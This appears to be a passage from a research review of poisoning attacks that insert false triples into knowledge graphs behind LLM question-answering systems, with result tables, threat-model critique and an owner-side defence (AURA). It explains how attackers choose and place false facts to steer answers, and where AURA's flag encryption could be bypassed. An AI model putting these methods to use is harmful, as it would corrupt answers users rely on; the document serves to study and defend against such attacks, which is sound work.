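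The false triple makes the dorin look closer to the question, though not as close as the crown. If nine other countries used the dorin instead of one, and none of them was near Lake Orlo in the graph, the dorin's value would be only 0.1. A widely used target answer may therefore benefit less from its position, although the scorer also uses the wording.

SubgraphRAG can select one half of a fallback path without the other. If the attacker had used a footballer called Pell as the bridge, the model might receive (Pell, currency, dorin) with nothing to connect it to the lake. Li and colleagues also tried lists of 200 and 500 triples, which helped stronger models answer questions but would leave more room for false triples.

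Zhao and colleagues did not attack Think-on-Graph, so this account is inferred from its design. A false triple has to survive each step of the search, where the model first chooses relations and then entities. The false triple uses the relation "currency", which the model would probably choose anyway to find the true answer. The dorin then has to be among the best three entities at that step, which leaves room for the crown as well. A fallback path would be more likely to fail, because the model would have to select a triple at the first step that says the lake is located in a footballer.

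Sun and colleagues also built a version that cuts the maximum number of model calls from 22 to 13 by no longer having the model choose entities. The model instead receives all the entities found through the chosen relations when it judges whether it can answer. A false entity attached to a useful relation would therefore reach the answering stage without an earlier check.

### Testing each triple's effect

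Zhao and colleagues insert triples that they expect a system to retrieve and treat as true, but they choose them without testing them on one. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) selects false facts by measuring their effect. The owner of a private graph adds these facts as a defense, so that a thief who copies the graph gets bad answers from it. The paper warns that a plausible false fact won't necessarily change the output.

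For each important entity in the graph, the method generates a set of candidate false links and nodes. It asks a question q using the original graph G, then asks it again with one candidate c added. It turns both answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measures how far apart they are:

distance between E(S(q, G)) and E(S(q, G ∪ {c}))

Here S is the question-answering system and E turns an answer into a vector. The method scores the candidates on questions from a relevant dataset and keeps the candidates with the greatest effect.

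A large distance doesn't prove that the second answer is false, because a longer or differently worded correct answer can also have a different vector. The approach also needs a working question-answering system and many trial runs, which the attacker in Zhao and colleagues' black-box tests did not have. But an attacker who can build a similar system could use this approach to discard triples that don't work. Tests of attacks that skip this step may therefore underestimate what a well-resourced attacker can do with the same number of triples.

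### The attacker and RoG use the same planner

The attacker can use a copy of RoG's planner to predict RoG's plans from the question alone. If both use the same settings, the attacker completes exactly the paths that RoG will follow. Even a bad plan works for the attacker, because RoG will produce the same one. Against the other systems, a badly predicted path may waste triples.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the test is still black-box. They point to earlier attacks on text-based retrieval that also let the attacker use the target system's language model, and add that an attacker could train a new planner from scratch. That seems realistic for a benchmark like this one, since Luo and colleagues trained RoG in 38 hours on two graphics processors. This is a reasonable defence of the threat model, but the comparison between RoG and the other systems is still unfair, because a separately trained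 planner would not always predict the same paths as RoG's.

RoG was the most vulnerable of the four systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because its graph-trained model writes the final answer, while GCR leaves the final choice to a general model. But when they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write RoG's final answers, RoG's F1 score on WebQSP still fell by 36% under attack, compared with 10% for GCR using the same model, so most of the difference seems to arise before the final answer. The shared planner could explain it, but so could the fact that RoG passes on every matching path while GCR keeps only ten. Repeating the attack on RoG with an independently trained planner would help separate these explanations.

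The planner may also have made the attack look stronger than it was against all four systems. Because the two benchmarks overlap, the planner had learned from some of the correct answers that the attacker was not supposed to know. When Li and colleagues trained RoG on one benchmark and tested it on the other, the share of shortest-path triples it retrieved fell from 71% to 59% on WebQSP and from 62% to 30% on CWQ. An attacker facing unfamiliar questions would probably also predict paths less accurately.

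Like RoG, GCR and SubgraphRAG were trained on the shortest paths between topic entities and answers, so an attacker can use RoG's planner to partly predict which parts of the graph they will search. Think-on-Graph and G-Retriever's search had no such training. The RoG results apply directly to an operator who runs RoG's published planner unchanged, because a real attacker can download the same model. A planner trained privately on different questions would be harder to predict, but these experiments didn't measure how much protection that would give.

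## What false triples do to the answers, and at which stage

On WebQSP, 20 false triples per question cut RoG's F1 score almost in half but lowered GCR's by only a tenth. Zhao and colleagues ran each system on the full test set with a clean graph, with 20 random edits per question as a control, and with 20 triples per question that complete false reasoning paths. Twenty triples are about 0.5% of the average question's Freebase subgraph. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the final answers in GCR and SubgraphRAG, while RoG and G-Retriever used their own fine-tuned models. G-Retriever has no CWQ results because processing that benchmark would have taken more than 100 hours.

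| System | Benchmark | F1, clean | F1, random edits | F1, attack | Relative loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 70.34% | 67.38% | 38.06% | 46% |
| GCR | WebQSP | 71.07% | 70.11% | 63.94% | 10% |
| G-Retriever | WebQSP | 52.39% | 52.20% | 46.31% | 12% |
| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 66.94% | 66.06% | 50.22% | 25% |
| RoG | CWQ | 54.86% | 49.83% | 36.45% | 34% |
| GCR | CWQ | 52.31% | 50.02% | 46.93% | 10% |
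| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 49.74% | 47.38% | 41.82% | 16% |

On WebQSP, the random edits lowered the systems' F1 by at most 3 points, while the attack lowered it by 6 to 32 points. The contrast is weaker on CWQ, where random edits lowered GCR's score by 2.3 points, over 40% of the 5.4-point drop under attack. RoG's Hit score on CWQ fell from 64.9% to 56.4% with random edits and to 47.9% under attack, so the drop from random edits was half as large.

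Zhao and colleagues don't explain why random edits do more harm on CWQ, but it is possibly because CWQ has more questions with several hops. On a one-hop question, a random edit gives the model a random entity as the answer, usually one of the wrong type. On a two-hop question, the random entity is an intermediate step, and the next relation may lead from it to an answer of the right type. For instance, a false nationality for Michelle Bachelet leads to a real language.

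Unlike the attack, the random edits ignore both the type of answer and the relation path, so the experiment can't show which of these matters more. It would help to also test plausible answers attached through irrelevant relations, and random entities attached through the predicted relations. Every random edit touched the topic entity, so distance from the question doesn't explain why these edits did so little. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) compared errors placed near the question with errors scattered over a whole graph, and found that scattered errors generally did their damage more gradually because fewer of them fell on a reasoning path. Ordinary mistakes spread across a large graph would presumably do even less harm than Zhao and colleagues' random edits.

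They attribute the smaller losses on CWQ to the difficulty of the benchmark, since a system that already fails many questions has fewer correct answers to lose. But RoG and SubgraphRAG also lost proportionally less on CWQ, and a proportional loss already accounts for a lower starting score. GCR lost 10% of its F1 on both benchmarks. RoG's planner also recovers fewer of the right triples on CWQ, so the attacker may have predicted the paths less well.

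Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of a point or two in these results deserve little weight. For example, G-Retriever's precision on WebQSP rose by 2 points after the random edits, while its recall fell by almost 4. It is hard to see why random false facts would make a system more precise.

### Wrong answers added beside right ones

F1 can fall because the system loses correct answers, gains false ones, or both, and these effects matter differently to a user. The full set of measures for RoG separates them.

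| Measure for RoG | WebQSP, clean | WebQSP, attack | Relative loss | CWQ, clean | CWQ, attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 85.87% | 75.61% | 12% | 64.94% | 47.95% | 26% |
| Recall | 76.06% | 63.86% | 16% | 57.57% | 43.58% | 24% |
| Precision | 74.00% | 34.16% | 54% | 56.64% | 35.95% | 37% |
| F1 | 70.34% | 38.06% | 46% | 54.86% | 36.45% | 34% |
| Hits@1 | 79.61% | 48.46% | 39% | 56.87% | 39.96% | 30% |
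| Exact match | 45.76% | 8.85% | 81% | 47.18% | 26.71% | 43% |

On WebQSP, RoG still gave at least one correct answer to three-quarters of the questions, but on average only a third of its answers were correct. It retrieved the true paths and mostly listed false answers beside the true ones. Correct answers disappeared more often on CWQ, where Hit fell by 17 points, compared with 10 on WebQSP. About 70% of CWQ questions have a single correct answer, and when a question calls for one answer, a model may be more likely to replace the correct answer with a false one than to list both.

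Exact match fell furthest because a single extra name makes an answer count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues read RoG's 81% drop as the share of correctly answered questions that the attack corrupted. That reading is correct if the attack didn't also turn any faulty answers into perfect ones. But "corrupted" answers range from completely false ones to a list of ten correct films with one wrong film added. If an application shows users only the top answer, the 39% fall in Hits@1 better reflects what those users see.

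Zhao and colleagues report SubgraphRAG's exact-match losses inconsistently. One passage gives losses of 65% on WebQSP and 34% on CWQ. In their table, the scores fall from 51.29% to 27.52% on WebQSP and from 41.57% to 32.91% on CWQ, which are relative losses of 46% and 21%. Another passage also gives 46% for WebQSP. The lower figures are almost certainly right.

An operator who tracked only Hit would barely notice the attack on the other systems. SubgraphRAG's Hit score on WebQSP fell only from 80.3% to 76.0%, even though it lost nearly half of its exact matches. GCR's fell from 89.8% to 85.8%, a drop that an ordinary software update might cause.

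### Counting the attacker's answers

The usual measure of how often a system gives the answers that the attacker wanted is the attack success rate, the share of questions that end in a target answer. It is ambiguous when a system returns a list. Zhao and colleagues use three measures that take the whole list into account. For question i, let P_i be the set of answers the system gives and T_i the set of target answers. Each measure is an average over all N questions:

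- Attack-oriented precision is the share of the system's answers that are target answers: (1/N) × Σ |P_i ∩ T_i| / |P_i|.
- Attack-oriented Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the top-ranked answer is a target answer.
- Attack-oriented mean reciprocal rank is (1/N) × Σ 1/rank_i, where rank_i is the position of the first target answer in the list. A question with no target answer in its list scores 0.

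Here are four invented outputs, in which T marks a target answer, C a correct answer and W some other wrong answer:

| Output, in order | Attack-oriented precision | Attack-oriented Hits@1 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, C | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C, T, T, T | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 31.25% | 25% | 37.5% |

An attack success rate can be interpreted only if its scoring rule is reported. For the same four outputs, the rate is 50% if a target answer anywhere in the answer list counts as a success, 25% if a target answer must come first, and 0% if the list must also contain no correct answer.

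Zhao and colleagues don't report how many questions had at least one target answer in the output, but their figures set a minimum. A target answer in first place adds 1 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, and one that first appears lower down adds at most 1/2. The share of questions with any target answer must therefore be at least

2 × (mean reciprocal rank) − (Hits@1)

using the attack-oriented version of both measures. The table gives this minimum, along with the number of points by which ordinary Hits@1 fell.

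| System | Benchmark | Attack-oriented precision | Attack-oriented Hits@1 | Attack-oriented mean reciprocal rank | Any target answer, at least | Fall in ordinary Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 49.7% | 42.8% | 56.3% | 69.9% | 31.2 points |
| RoG | CWQ | 46.1% | 43.2% | 48.1% | 53.1% | 16.9 points |
| GCR | WebQSP | 13.5% | 14.4% | 18.1% | 21.8% | 9.4 points |
| GCR | CWQ | 18.4% | 19.1% | 21.5% | 23.9% | 5.6 points |
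| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 27.0% | 18.9% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 10.5 points |
| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 30.3% | 29.0% | 31.1% | 33.2% | 7.6 points |
| G-Retriever | WebQSP | 13.0% | 15.0% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 4.9 points |

Even GCR, which lost only a tenth of its F1, gave a target answer to more than one question in five.

The last column helps explain a pattern that Zhao and colleagues noticed but did not explain, which is that GCR and SubgraphRAG gave more target answers on CWQ than on WebQSP but lost less accuracy. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG ranked a target answer first for 29% of the questions, while its Hits@1 fell by only 7.6 points. Unless the attack also corrected many answers, SubgraphRAG must already have got most of those questions wrong. On the clean graph, 46% of its top answers on CWQ were wrong, compared with 23% on WebQSP, so the attacker had twice the share of wrong answers to replace. Replacing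 one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, even though it lets the attacker choose the answer.

Some of these target answers might have appeared without any attack. A system's ordinary mistakes tend to be plausible, as the names GPT-4 suggested were, and a few of those names may even have been correct. Zhao and colleagues take the measures as confirmation that the attack, and not the models' own errors, caused most of the damage, but establishing that would require the same measures on the clean outputs, which they don't report. The case is still convincing for RoG on WebQSP, where only 20.4% of top answers were wrong on the clean graph and 42.8% were target answers under attack. For G-Retriever, 35.5% of top answers were wrong on the clean graph and 15.0% were target answers under attack, so ordinary mistakes could account for a larger share of its target answers.

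### From retrieval to the final answer

Zhao and colleagues traced the false triples through RoG and SubgraphRAG to find the stage at which the attack succeeds or fails. For over 90% of the questions, the retriever returned at least one false triple leading to a target answer. Among those questions, adoption, meaning that a target answer appeared in the final output, was much less common. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG adopted a target answer for only about half of the questions for which it had retrieved such a triple.

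RoG's high retrieval rate is unsurprising because the attacker had a copy of its planner. SubgraphRAG's rate is better evidence because SubgraphRAG scores each triple with a separately trained network. But the attacker had up to 20 chances per question and only one had to succeed, so the retrieval rate doesn't measure what share of the false triples were retrieved. An operator would need that share to estimate the effect of a smaller attack.

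Zhao and colleagues describe the answering models' response as polarised, meaning that a model either rejects the false material completely or lets it dominate the answer. Their numbers for RoG on WebQSP fit this description poorly. At least 69.9% of its outputs contained a target answer and 75.6% contained a correct one, so at least 45% must have contained both (assuming that few target answers were in fact correct). In the outputs with a target answer, target answers made up at most 71% of the list on average. For SubgraphRAG on CWQ, the adoption rate of about half implies an average share of roughly two-thirds. The false answers tend to outnumber the true ones, but they would do so even if the model were equally likely to include every candidate, because there are five target answers and often just one correct answer.

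They conclude that retrieval is the main weakness, because none of the retrievers can effectively exclude false triples. The retrievers do have this flaw, but the two counts don't establish how much of the lost accuracy each stage causes. False triples can mislead the model and, in GCR and SubgraphRAG, can also push true triples out of a list of limited length.

In their study of reworded questions, Kumar and Mishra separated retrieval from answering by giving the system each reworded question with the subgraph it had retrieved for the original wording. Accuracy on CWQ was 52.8%, almost the same as for the original questions. When the system had to retrieve with the new wording, it lost 52.2 points, 52.1 of them because the subgraph changed. A similar test would work for poisoning, though Zhao and colleagues did not run one. The tester would take the subgraph retrieved from the poisoned graph,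 delete the false triples and ask the question again. If the correct answers came back, the false triples must have misled the model; otherwise, they must have displaced true ones.

Related evidence suggests that irrelevant triples alone do little harm. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave four models 50 triples for each of 125 questions about Wikidata. Canedo always kept the triples on the path to the answer and replaced more and more of the others with facts about unrelated entities. Replacing all of the others, about half the prompt, changed F1 by only 0.3 points. So when the true path still reaches the model, false triples probably do harm by offering a rival answer. Losing the true path does far more harm, so false triples that displace it are a serious risk in systems that pass the model only a short list.

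In tests on extracted graphs, the gap between retrieval and adoption was sometimes much wider and sometimes almost absent. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested poisoning attacks on LightRAG, a system that builds its graph from documents, using questions about building rules. Retrieval returned 96% to 97% of the planted material. The attack disrupted about half of the answers, but only about 18% contained the value the attacker wanted.

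In *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), the attacker's false relation appeared in the system's reasoning for 91.9% of the questions in one benchmark, and the attack succeeded on 89.2%. For each false relation, the attacker planted three passages and five invented supporting entities, which may have made the claim harder to reject. The two studies also start counting at different stages. Many retrieved facts never appear in the model's reasoning, so a high success rate is easier to achieve among those that do.

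### Changing the model that writes the answer

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether some language models resist false triples better than others. They had six models, including RoG's own fine-tuned model, answer the WebQSP questions using RoG's retrieved paths and prompts, with only small changes of format.

| Answering model | F1, clean | F1, attack | Relative loss | Hits@1, clean | Hits@1, attack | Exact match, clean | Exact match, attack |
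|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.00% | 22.78% | 44% | 46.56% | 26.78% | 7.49% | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.20% | 32.02% | 41% | 32.49% | 27.70% | 26.78% | 5.77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.51% | 36.19% | 36% | 64.13% | 35.75% | 31.02% | 3.87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.69% | 33.00% | 43% | 67.04% | 37.70% | 41.94% | 11.81% |
| GPT-4 | 61.33% | 37.31% | 39% | 61.36% | 32.49% | 41.34% | 8.91% |
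| RoG's own model | 70.34% | 38.06% | 46% | 79.61% | 48.46% | 45.76% | 8.85% |

They conclude that models with stronger graph reasoning are also more sensitive to poisoning, but the evidence is thin. RoG's model had the highest clean F1 and the largest relative loss, but Llama 2, with the lowest clean F1, lost almost as much. The other four models show no clear order, and across all six the rank correlation between clean F1 and relative loss is only 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Better models did lose more F1 points, but they also had more points to lose.

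Other measures rank the models differently. RoG's own model lost 39% of its Hits@1, less than any other model except Llama 3.1, whose score before the attack was unusually low. DeepSeek-V3 kept the largest share of its exact matches. Zhao and colleagues call the differences in robustness marginal. RoG's model had the highest F1 and Hits@1 both before and after the attack, so replacing it with GPT-4 for safety would have made the system less accurate in either case.

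RoG's model differs from the others in its training data as well as its skill with graphs. Luo and colleagues trained it on questions from these benchmarks together with the retrieved paths, which were generally reliable. That could teach a model to repeat whatever is at the end of a path. A fairer test of the claim would be to train one model on graph reasoning to different degrees and measure how often each version adopts the same false triples.

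Related work gives mixed evidence on whether larger or stronger models are easier to mislead. *MillStone* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Su and colleagues, who built 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence from Wikidata and found that larger models were more susceptible to conflicting information than smaller models of the same family. Conflicts that seemed reasonable also confused the models more than blatant errors did, which suits an attacker who picks plausible answers. *SKA-Bench* (2025), however, found that stronger models coped better with unhelpful triples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.2% there when the unhelpful triples were at least four hops away and 55.1% when they were less than two hops away. Those triples were true but irrelevant, so a model could score well by ignoring them and still believe a false one.

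Zhao and colleagues' comparison also doesn't account for what each model could answer without retrieval. A model that adopts "Dutch" as a language of Chile has given up a correct answer only if it could otherwise have named the real languages. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) first asked each model 100 questions without retrieval, then counted only those it had answered correctly, which were 74 for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama 3.1. When given three false text passages, GPT-4o answered 57% of its counted questions incorrectly and Llama 56%.

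GPT-4o's greater knowledge did not make it harder to mislead. But the models also got 38% and 42% of their known questions wrong when given three genuine Wikipedia passages, so the false content added only 19 and 15 points. Repeating the model comparison with false triples would therefore require answers without retrieval and answers with clean retrieval as controls.

### Newer models and step-by-step search

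The models in these poisoning results all date from early 2025 or before, and most are older. No published test appears to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' attack with the models of 2026. The closest is another experiment by Canedo, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Canedo replaced the whole subgraph for each question with the subgraph for a different question. When the prompt allowed the models to also use their own knowledge, F1 fell from 62.7% to 23.1%. When the prompt limited them to the facts provided, F1 fell from 57.9% to 0.5%, because the models mostly declined to answer.

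The 23.1% came almost entirely from model memory. F1 was 55.1% on questions that a model could answer without a graph and 0.6% on those it could not. GPT-5 scored 38.7% with the wrong subgraph and 33.4% with no subgraph, although the prompts for the two conditions differed slightly. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped to 2.7% with the wrong subgraph. Memory is likely to help little with a private graph full of facts that no model has seen in training.

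Canedo points out that the wrong-subgraph test was not an attack. The wrong triples were true statements about something else, so the models had no plausible false answer to adopt, and the correct path was missing. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the true path usually remained available and the false one was designed to compete with it. The wrong-subgraph result is therefore a poor guide to how often GPT-5 would repeat a planted answer.

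Tests of fairly recent models with false text give another reason not to infer robustness from clean scores. In *RAGStress* (2026), the accuracy of five systems differed by 44 points without retrieval but by only 1.4 points with clean documents. False facts in the documents widened the gap again. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 50.4%, and one model that was slightly more accurate than another without retrieval was 45 points less robust.

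Larger models may be better at spotting false triples. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested how well open-weight models of various sizes could sort triples about Czech and Slovak topics into factual, counterfactual and fictional, and the larger ones were more accurate. The models had to judge directly whether the input was true, which a question-answering prompt normally doesn't require. A model that can recognise a false triple may still use it when the prompt presents it as evidence.

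The other gap is that no published experiment seems to have inserted false triples into the graph behind Think-on-Graph or a similar step-by-step explorer and measured the answers. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested AI agents on their poisoned software graph in 2026, and the agents accepted the false data in all 539 valid trials with direct questions. But those agents queried the graph through database tools and did not choose among competing reasoning paths. Sun and colleagues argue that Think-on-Graph's explicit paths let people trace a wrong answer back to the triple behind it and correct the graph, which would help once someone had noticed the error. It is still unknown whether the search itself would discard a false triple more often than RoG or SubgraphRAG does. Results for those systems can't settle this, because an explorer's model makes a choice at every hop.

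## How few false triples suffice

The damage in the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues came from 20 false triples per question. The paper defines the attacker's budget in two ways. Its threat model allows up to K triples per question, but its experiments allow up to K for each target answer. With K = 4 and five target answers, the attacker may insert 4 × 5 = 20 triples per question. A reader who saw only the first definition would think that four triples per question caused the damage.

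### What 20 triples amount to

The table compares 20 false triples with five sets of true ones. The second row covers the part of Freebase that Luo and colleagues extracted for the two benchmarks together.

| Compared with | True triples | 20 false triples as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The average WebQSP question's piece of Freebase | 4,228 | 0.47% |
| The part of Freebase behind both benchmarks | 8,309,195 | 0.00024% |
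| All of Freebase | about 126 million | 0.000016% |
| A two-hop path to one correct answer | 2 | 1,000% |
| A one-hop path to one correct answer | 1 | 2,000% |

An attacker needs many more false triples to corrupt a whole benchmark. Poisoning all 1,628 WebQSP test questions takes up to 32,560 triples, and adding the 3,531 CWQ questions raises that limit to 103,180, or 1.2% of the 8.3 million triples behind the two benchmarks. The attacker might need fewer, because some false triples might serve several questions.

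The last two rows are more relevant to the answer than the first three, because the language model never receives the whole piece. For the question about Michelle Bachelet, RoG's seven retrieved paths contained nine different triples, six of them false. So a budget of about 0.5% of an average piece produced two-thirds of the different triples the model received.

The effect also depends on how many correct answers a question has. The same 20 triples add five false candidates to a one-hop question, which is enough to outnumber one correct answer but not ten. Half of the WebQSP questions and 70% of the CWQ questions have one correct answer, so the attacker's candidates are usually in the majority.

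Ranking the attacks by budget would mean little, partly because other studies use units that don't convert into triples per question. LoSA's budget is a number of deletions per question, Tang and colleagues delete a percentage of the triples that connect parts of the graph, and the targeted attack in *GraphRAG under Fire* used about 166 tokens of planted text per question. One of the attacks by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues changed only the properties of a single node. As *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* points out, each graph attack also has its own test system and definition of success.

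### Two, four and six triples per target answer

Zhao and colleagues repeated their WebQSP attack on RoG and GCR with two, four and six triples for each of the five target answers. The last column is the minimum share of questions whose output contained at least one target answer, calculated as before from their attack-oriented measures.

| System | Triples per target answer | Triples per question | F1 | Hits@1 | Exact match | Any target answer, at least |
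|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 0 | 0 | 70.3% | 79.6% | 45.8% | – |
| RoG | 2 | 10 | 43.1% | 54.6% | 11.7% | 64.7% |
| RoG | 4 | 20 | 38.1% | 48.5% | 8.8% | 69.9% |
| RoG | 6 | 30 | 36.3% | 46.9% | 8.7% | 69.1% |
| GCR | 0 | 0 | 71.1% | 78.5% | 44.3% | – |
| GCR | 2 | 10 | 65.5% | 72.0% | 36.2% | 20.6% |
| GCR | 4 | 20 | 64.0% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 21.8% |
| GCR | 6 | 30 | 63.9% | 68.5% | 34.8% | 21.8% |

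The first ten triples per question lowered RoG's F1 by 27.2 points, the next ten by 5.0, and the last ten by 1.8. For GCR, the losses were 5.6, 1.5 and 0.1 points. The effect levels off beyond four triples per target answer, as Zhao and colleagues say, but most of the levelling had already happened by two. In both systems, the first ten triples caused nearly 80% of the F1 loss from all 30.

The experiment did not test one triple per target answer. The curve is steepest somewhere between zero and two, where there are no measurements, so the results don't show the smallest number of triples that works. One per target answer might do almost as much damage as two, or much less.

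Every attack promoted five target answers at once, and the last column counts a question if any of the five appeared. With ten triples per question, at least 64.7% of RoG's outputs contained a target answer. If each of those outputs contained only one, an average target answer appeared in about 13% of outputs. The lower figure matters to an attacker who needs one particular false answer, such as a wrong dose for a drug. A single target answer would not compete with other false answers, so it might appear more often, but none of these attacks tested that.

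### Why extra triples stop helping

Zhao and colleagues say the scores levelled off because they were already too low to fall much further. This explains RoG's exact match, since with four triples per target answer RoG gave a perfectly correct list for only 8.8% of the questions. It explains little else in the table, because RoG's top answer was still correct for nearly half of the questions and GCR still gave a perfect list for over a third.

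They add that the extra triples mainly move target answers higher up the list. The evidence for this is slight. Going from four triples to six raised the share of RoG's outputs that listed a target answer first from 42.8% to 43.5%, but lowered GCR's from 14.4% to 14.2%.

A better explanation is that a false triple has to pass two thresholds, and a bigger budget helps mostly with the first. The retriever must select the triple, and then the model must adopt the target answer. Suppose each of k triples for one target answer has a chance p of being retrieved, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

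1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model adopts a retrieved target answer with probability a, however many triples support it, the attack succeeds with probability

a × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

With invented values of p = 0.5 and a = 0.6, an attack with one false triple succeeds 30% of the time, with two 45%, with four 56% and with six 59%. Adding more triples can't raise the success rate above 60%, because the remaining failures happen after retrieval. Real triples are less independent than this calculation assumes. If the attacker predicts the wrong relation path, all the triples built on it fail together, so the success rate levels off even earlier.

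The measurements fit this explanation. At four triples per target answer, RoG already retrieved at least one false triple leading to a target answer for over 95% of the questions, so adding more triples could raise that share only slightly. Zhao and colleagues do not report the retrieval rates for two and six triples, which would test the explanation directly.

The design of each system also limits what extra triples can do. A larger K adds paths to the same five target answers, not new answers. RoG follows three relation paths. If all three have one hop, the attacker can link each target answer to the topic entity in only three ways that RoG will follow, so a fourth triple has no effect. On longer paths, the attacker may have to use random bridge entities, which require two triples per path and are easier to reject.

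GCR passes on only ten paths, so 20 or 30 false triples compete with each other as well as with the true ones. When Luo and colleagues varied the number of paths from 1 to 20 on a clean graph, GCR found more correct answers with more paths, but F1 peaked at ten because the later paths added noise. Passing on fewer than ten would leave less room for false paths but would also lose true ones. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the number of paths under attack.

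Repetition seems to have little effect on the model's answers. It would matter much more in a system that counts paths, because every additional false path would count as a vote, and losses would probably keep growing with the budget. Luo and colleagues tried a version of RoG that returned the five answers with the most retrieved paths instead of the model's own answers. Its F1 on clean WebQSP questions was 48.0%, compared with 70.8% for the normal version.

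### AURA, a graph poisoned by its owner

*Making Theft Useless*, from January 2026, uses the most false triples of any paper in this literature, and it uses them as a defence. Its method, AURA (Active Utility Reduction via Adulteration), fills a company's private graph with false facts so that the graph is useless to anyone who steals it. The thief might be an employee or an intruder who runs the copy on a private system. A watermark would not help because the owner never sees that system's output, and encrypting the whole graph would make each search too slow.

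AURA first chooses where to put the false facts. It looks for a minimum vertex cover, which is the smallest set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link in the graph. Choosing the best-connected nodes instead could leave whole regions of the graph without false facts.

The invented graph around Lake Orlo has seven entities and six links. Varnia touches four of them. The other two links, between Lake Orlo and River Sim and between Dorland and the dorin, share no entity, so the smallest cover has three entities, for example Varnia, Lake Orlo and Dorland.

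Finding the smallest cover becomes very slow as a graph grows. An exact solver needed 56 minutes for 150,000 nodes and found no solution for 180,000 in a reasonable time. For larger graphs AURA uses an approximation that gives each node u the score

sum over its neighbours v of (number of links of u) / (number of links of v)

The method takes the node with the highest score, removes it with all its links, and repeats until no links remain. Varnia scores 4/2 + 4/1 + 4/1 + 4/2 = 12, and no other node in the Lake Orlo graph scores above 2.5, so the method removes Varnia first. On a WebQSP graph with 1.76 million entities, the method found a cover of 19,924 nodes, about 1% smaller than the covers from five alternative methods.

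The second step generates two kinds of candidate falsehoods. False links come from link prediction, which normally fills gaps in a graph by scoring how plausible an unseen triple is. For the triple (Titanic, directed by, James Cameron), AURA selects the most plausible directors of *Titanic* other than Cameron, which yields false triples such as the paper's example, (Titanic, directed by, Martin Scorsese).

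This method can produce true statements by accident. The rule excludes only the tail of the current triple, so for a film with two directors, the method could propose the other director. The model is also normally used to find true facts missing from the graph.

The other kind of falsehood is an extra node. AURA gives a language model the name of a chosen node and asks for another name in the same category but with a very different meaning. It then adds a node with that name and copies every link of the original to it. For *Titanic*, the model suggested "Sinking of the Lusitania", so the graph now lists James Cameron as the director of both, and a question about the films he directed would retrieve both titles. Copied nodes mislead a system that starts from a neighbour of the chosen node, while false links mislead one that starts from the chosen node itself.

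For each chosen node, AURA's third step keeps the candidate that changes the test answers most. Picking candidates at random instead made AURA 10% to 15% less harmful. Random picks would still have spoiled at least four-fifths of the answers, so most of AURA's harm does not depend on this step.

The fourth step lets the owner filter out the false data. Every node and link, true or false, gets an extra property with an ordinary name, such as "remark", that holds an encrypted flag, 1 for false and 0 for true. After each search, the owner's system decrypts the flags of the retrieved nodes, discards the false nodes and everything attached to them, and then checks the links. In the tests, the owner's answers and retrieved facts matched those from the clean graph every time. Total response time rose by 1.2% to 14%, depending on the graph.

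AURA encrypts its flags with AES, a standard cipher. The paper's security proof assumes that two encrypted flags look unrelated even when the flags are equal, which requires fresh random input for each flag. But the published formula takes only the key and the flag. Without random input, all true facts would have the same encrypted flag, and all false facts would share a different one. A thief who recognised a few true facts could then delete all the false ones without breaking the cipher.

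### What happened to the thief's answers

AURA's designers tested it on MetaQA (questions about films), WebQSP, FB15k-237 (another part of Freebase) and a graph extracted from the Wikipedia passages in HotpotQA. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B as the thief's model. With the adulterated graph, the system got 94.3% to 95.6% of the questions it had answered correctly with the clean graph wrong. On each graph, the results for the four models differed by less than one percentage point. On MetaQA, this share rose slightly with the number of hops in the question, from 94.7% for one to 95.8% for three.

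The paper also expresses the result as an accuracy of about 5% for the thief. This is the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct, so the thief's accuracy over all questions would be lower.

The scoring rule was strict. GPT-4o compared the new answer with the clean one and decided whether they had the same meaning, so adding one false item to a correct list could count as a failure. On MetaQA, 56.6% of the wrong answers still contained the true fact beside a false one. Another 24.7% were entirely wrong, and in 18.7% the model declined to answer. Applied to the 94.7% of one-hop answers that went wrong, these shares give:

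| Outcome for a previously correct answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Unchanged in meaning | 5.3% |
| True fact mixed with false ones | 53.6% |
| Entirely wrong | 23.4% |
| No answer | 17.7% |

Under the Hit measure, which requires only one correct answer in the output, the thief's system would have kept about 59% of its correct answers. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they attacked RoG, which mostly listed false answers beside true ones.

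In one published example, a system was asked for the genre of the film *Addicted*. With the clean graph, it retrieved five facts and answered "Drama, Thriller". With the poisoned graph, it retrieved 20 facts, only two of which were among the original five, and answered "Thriller, Drama, Comedy". The second answer is incorrect, though a user would probably find it tolerable.

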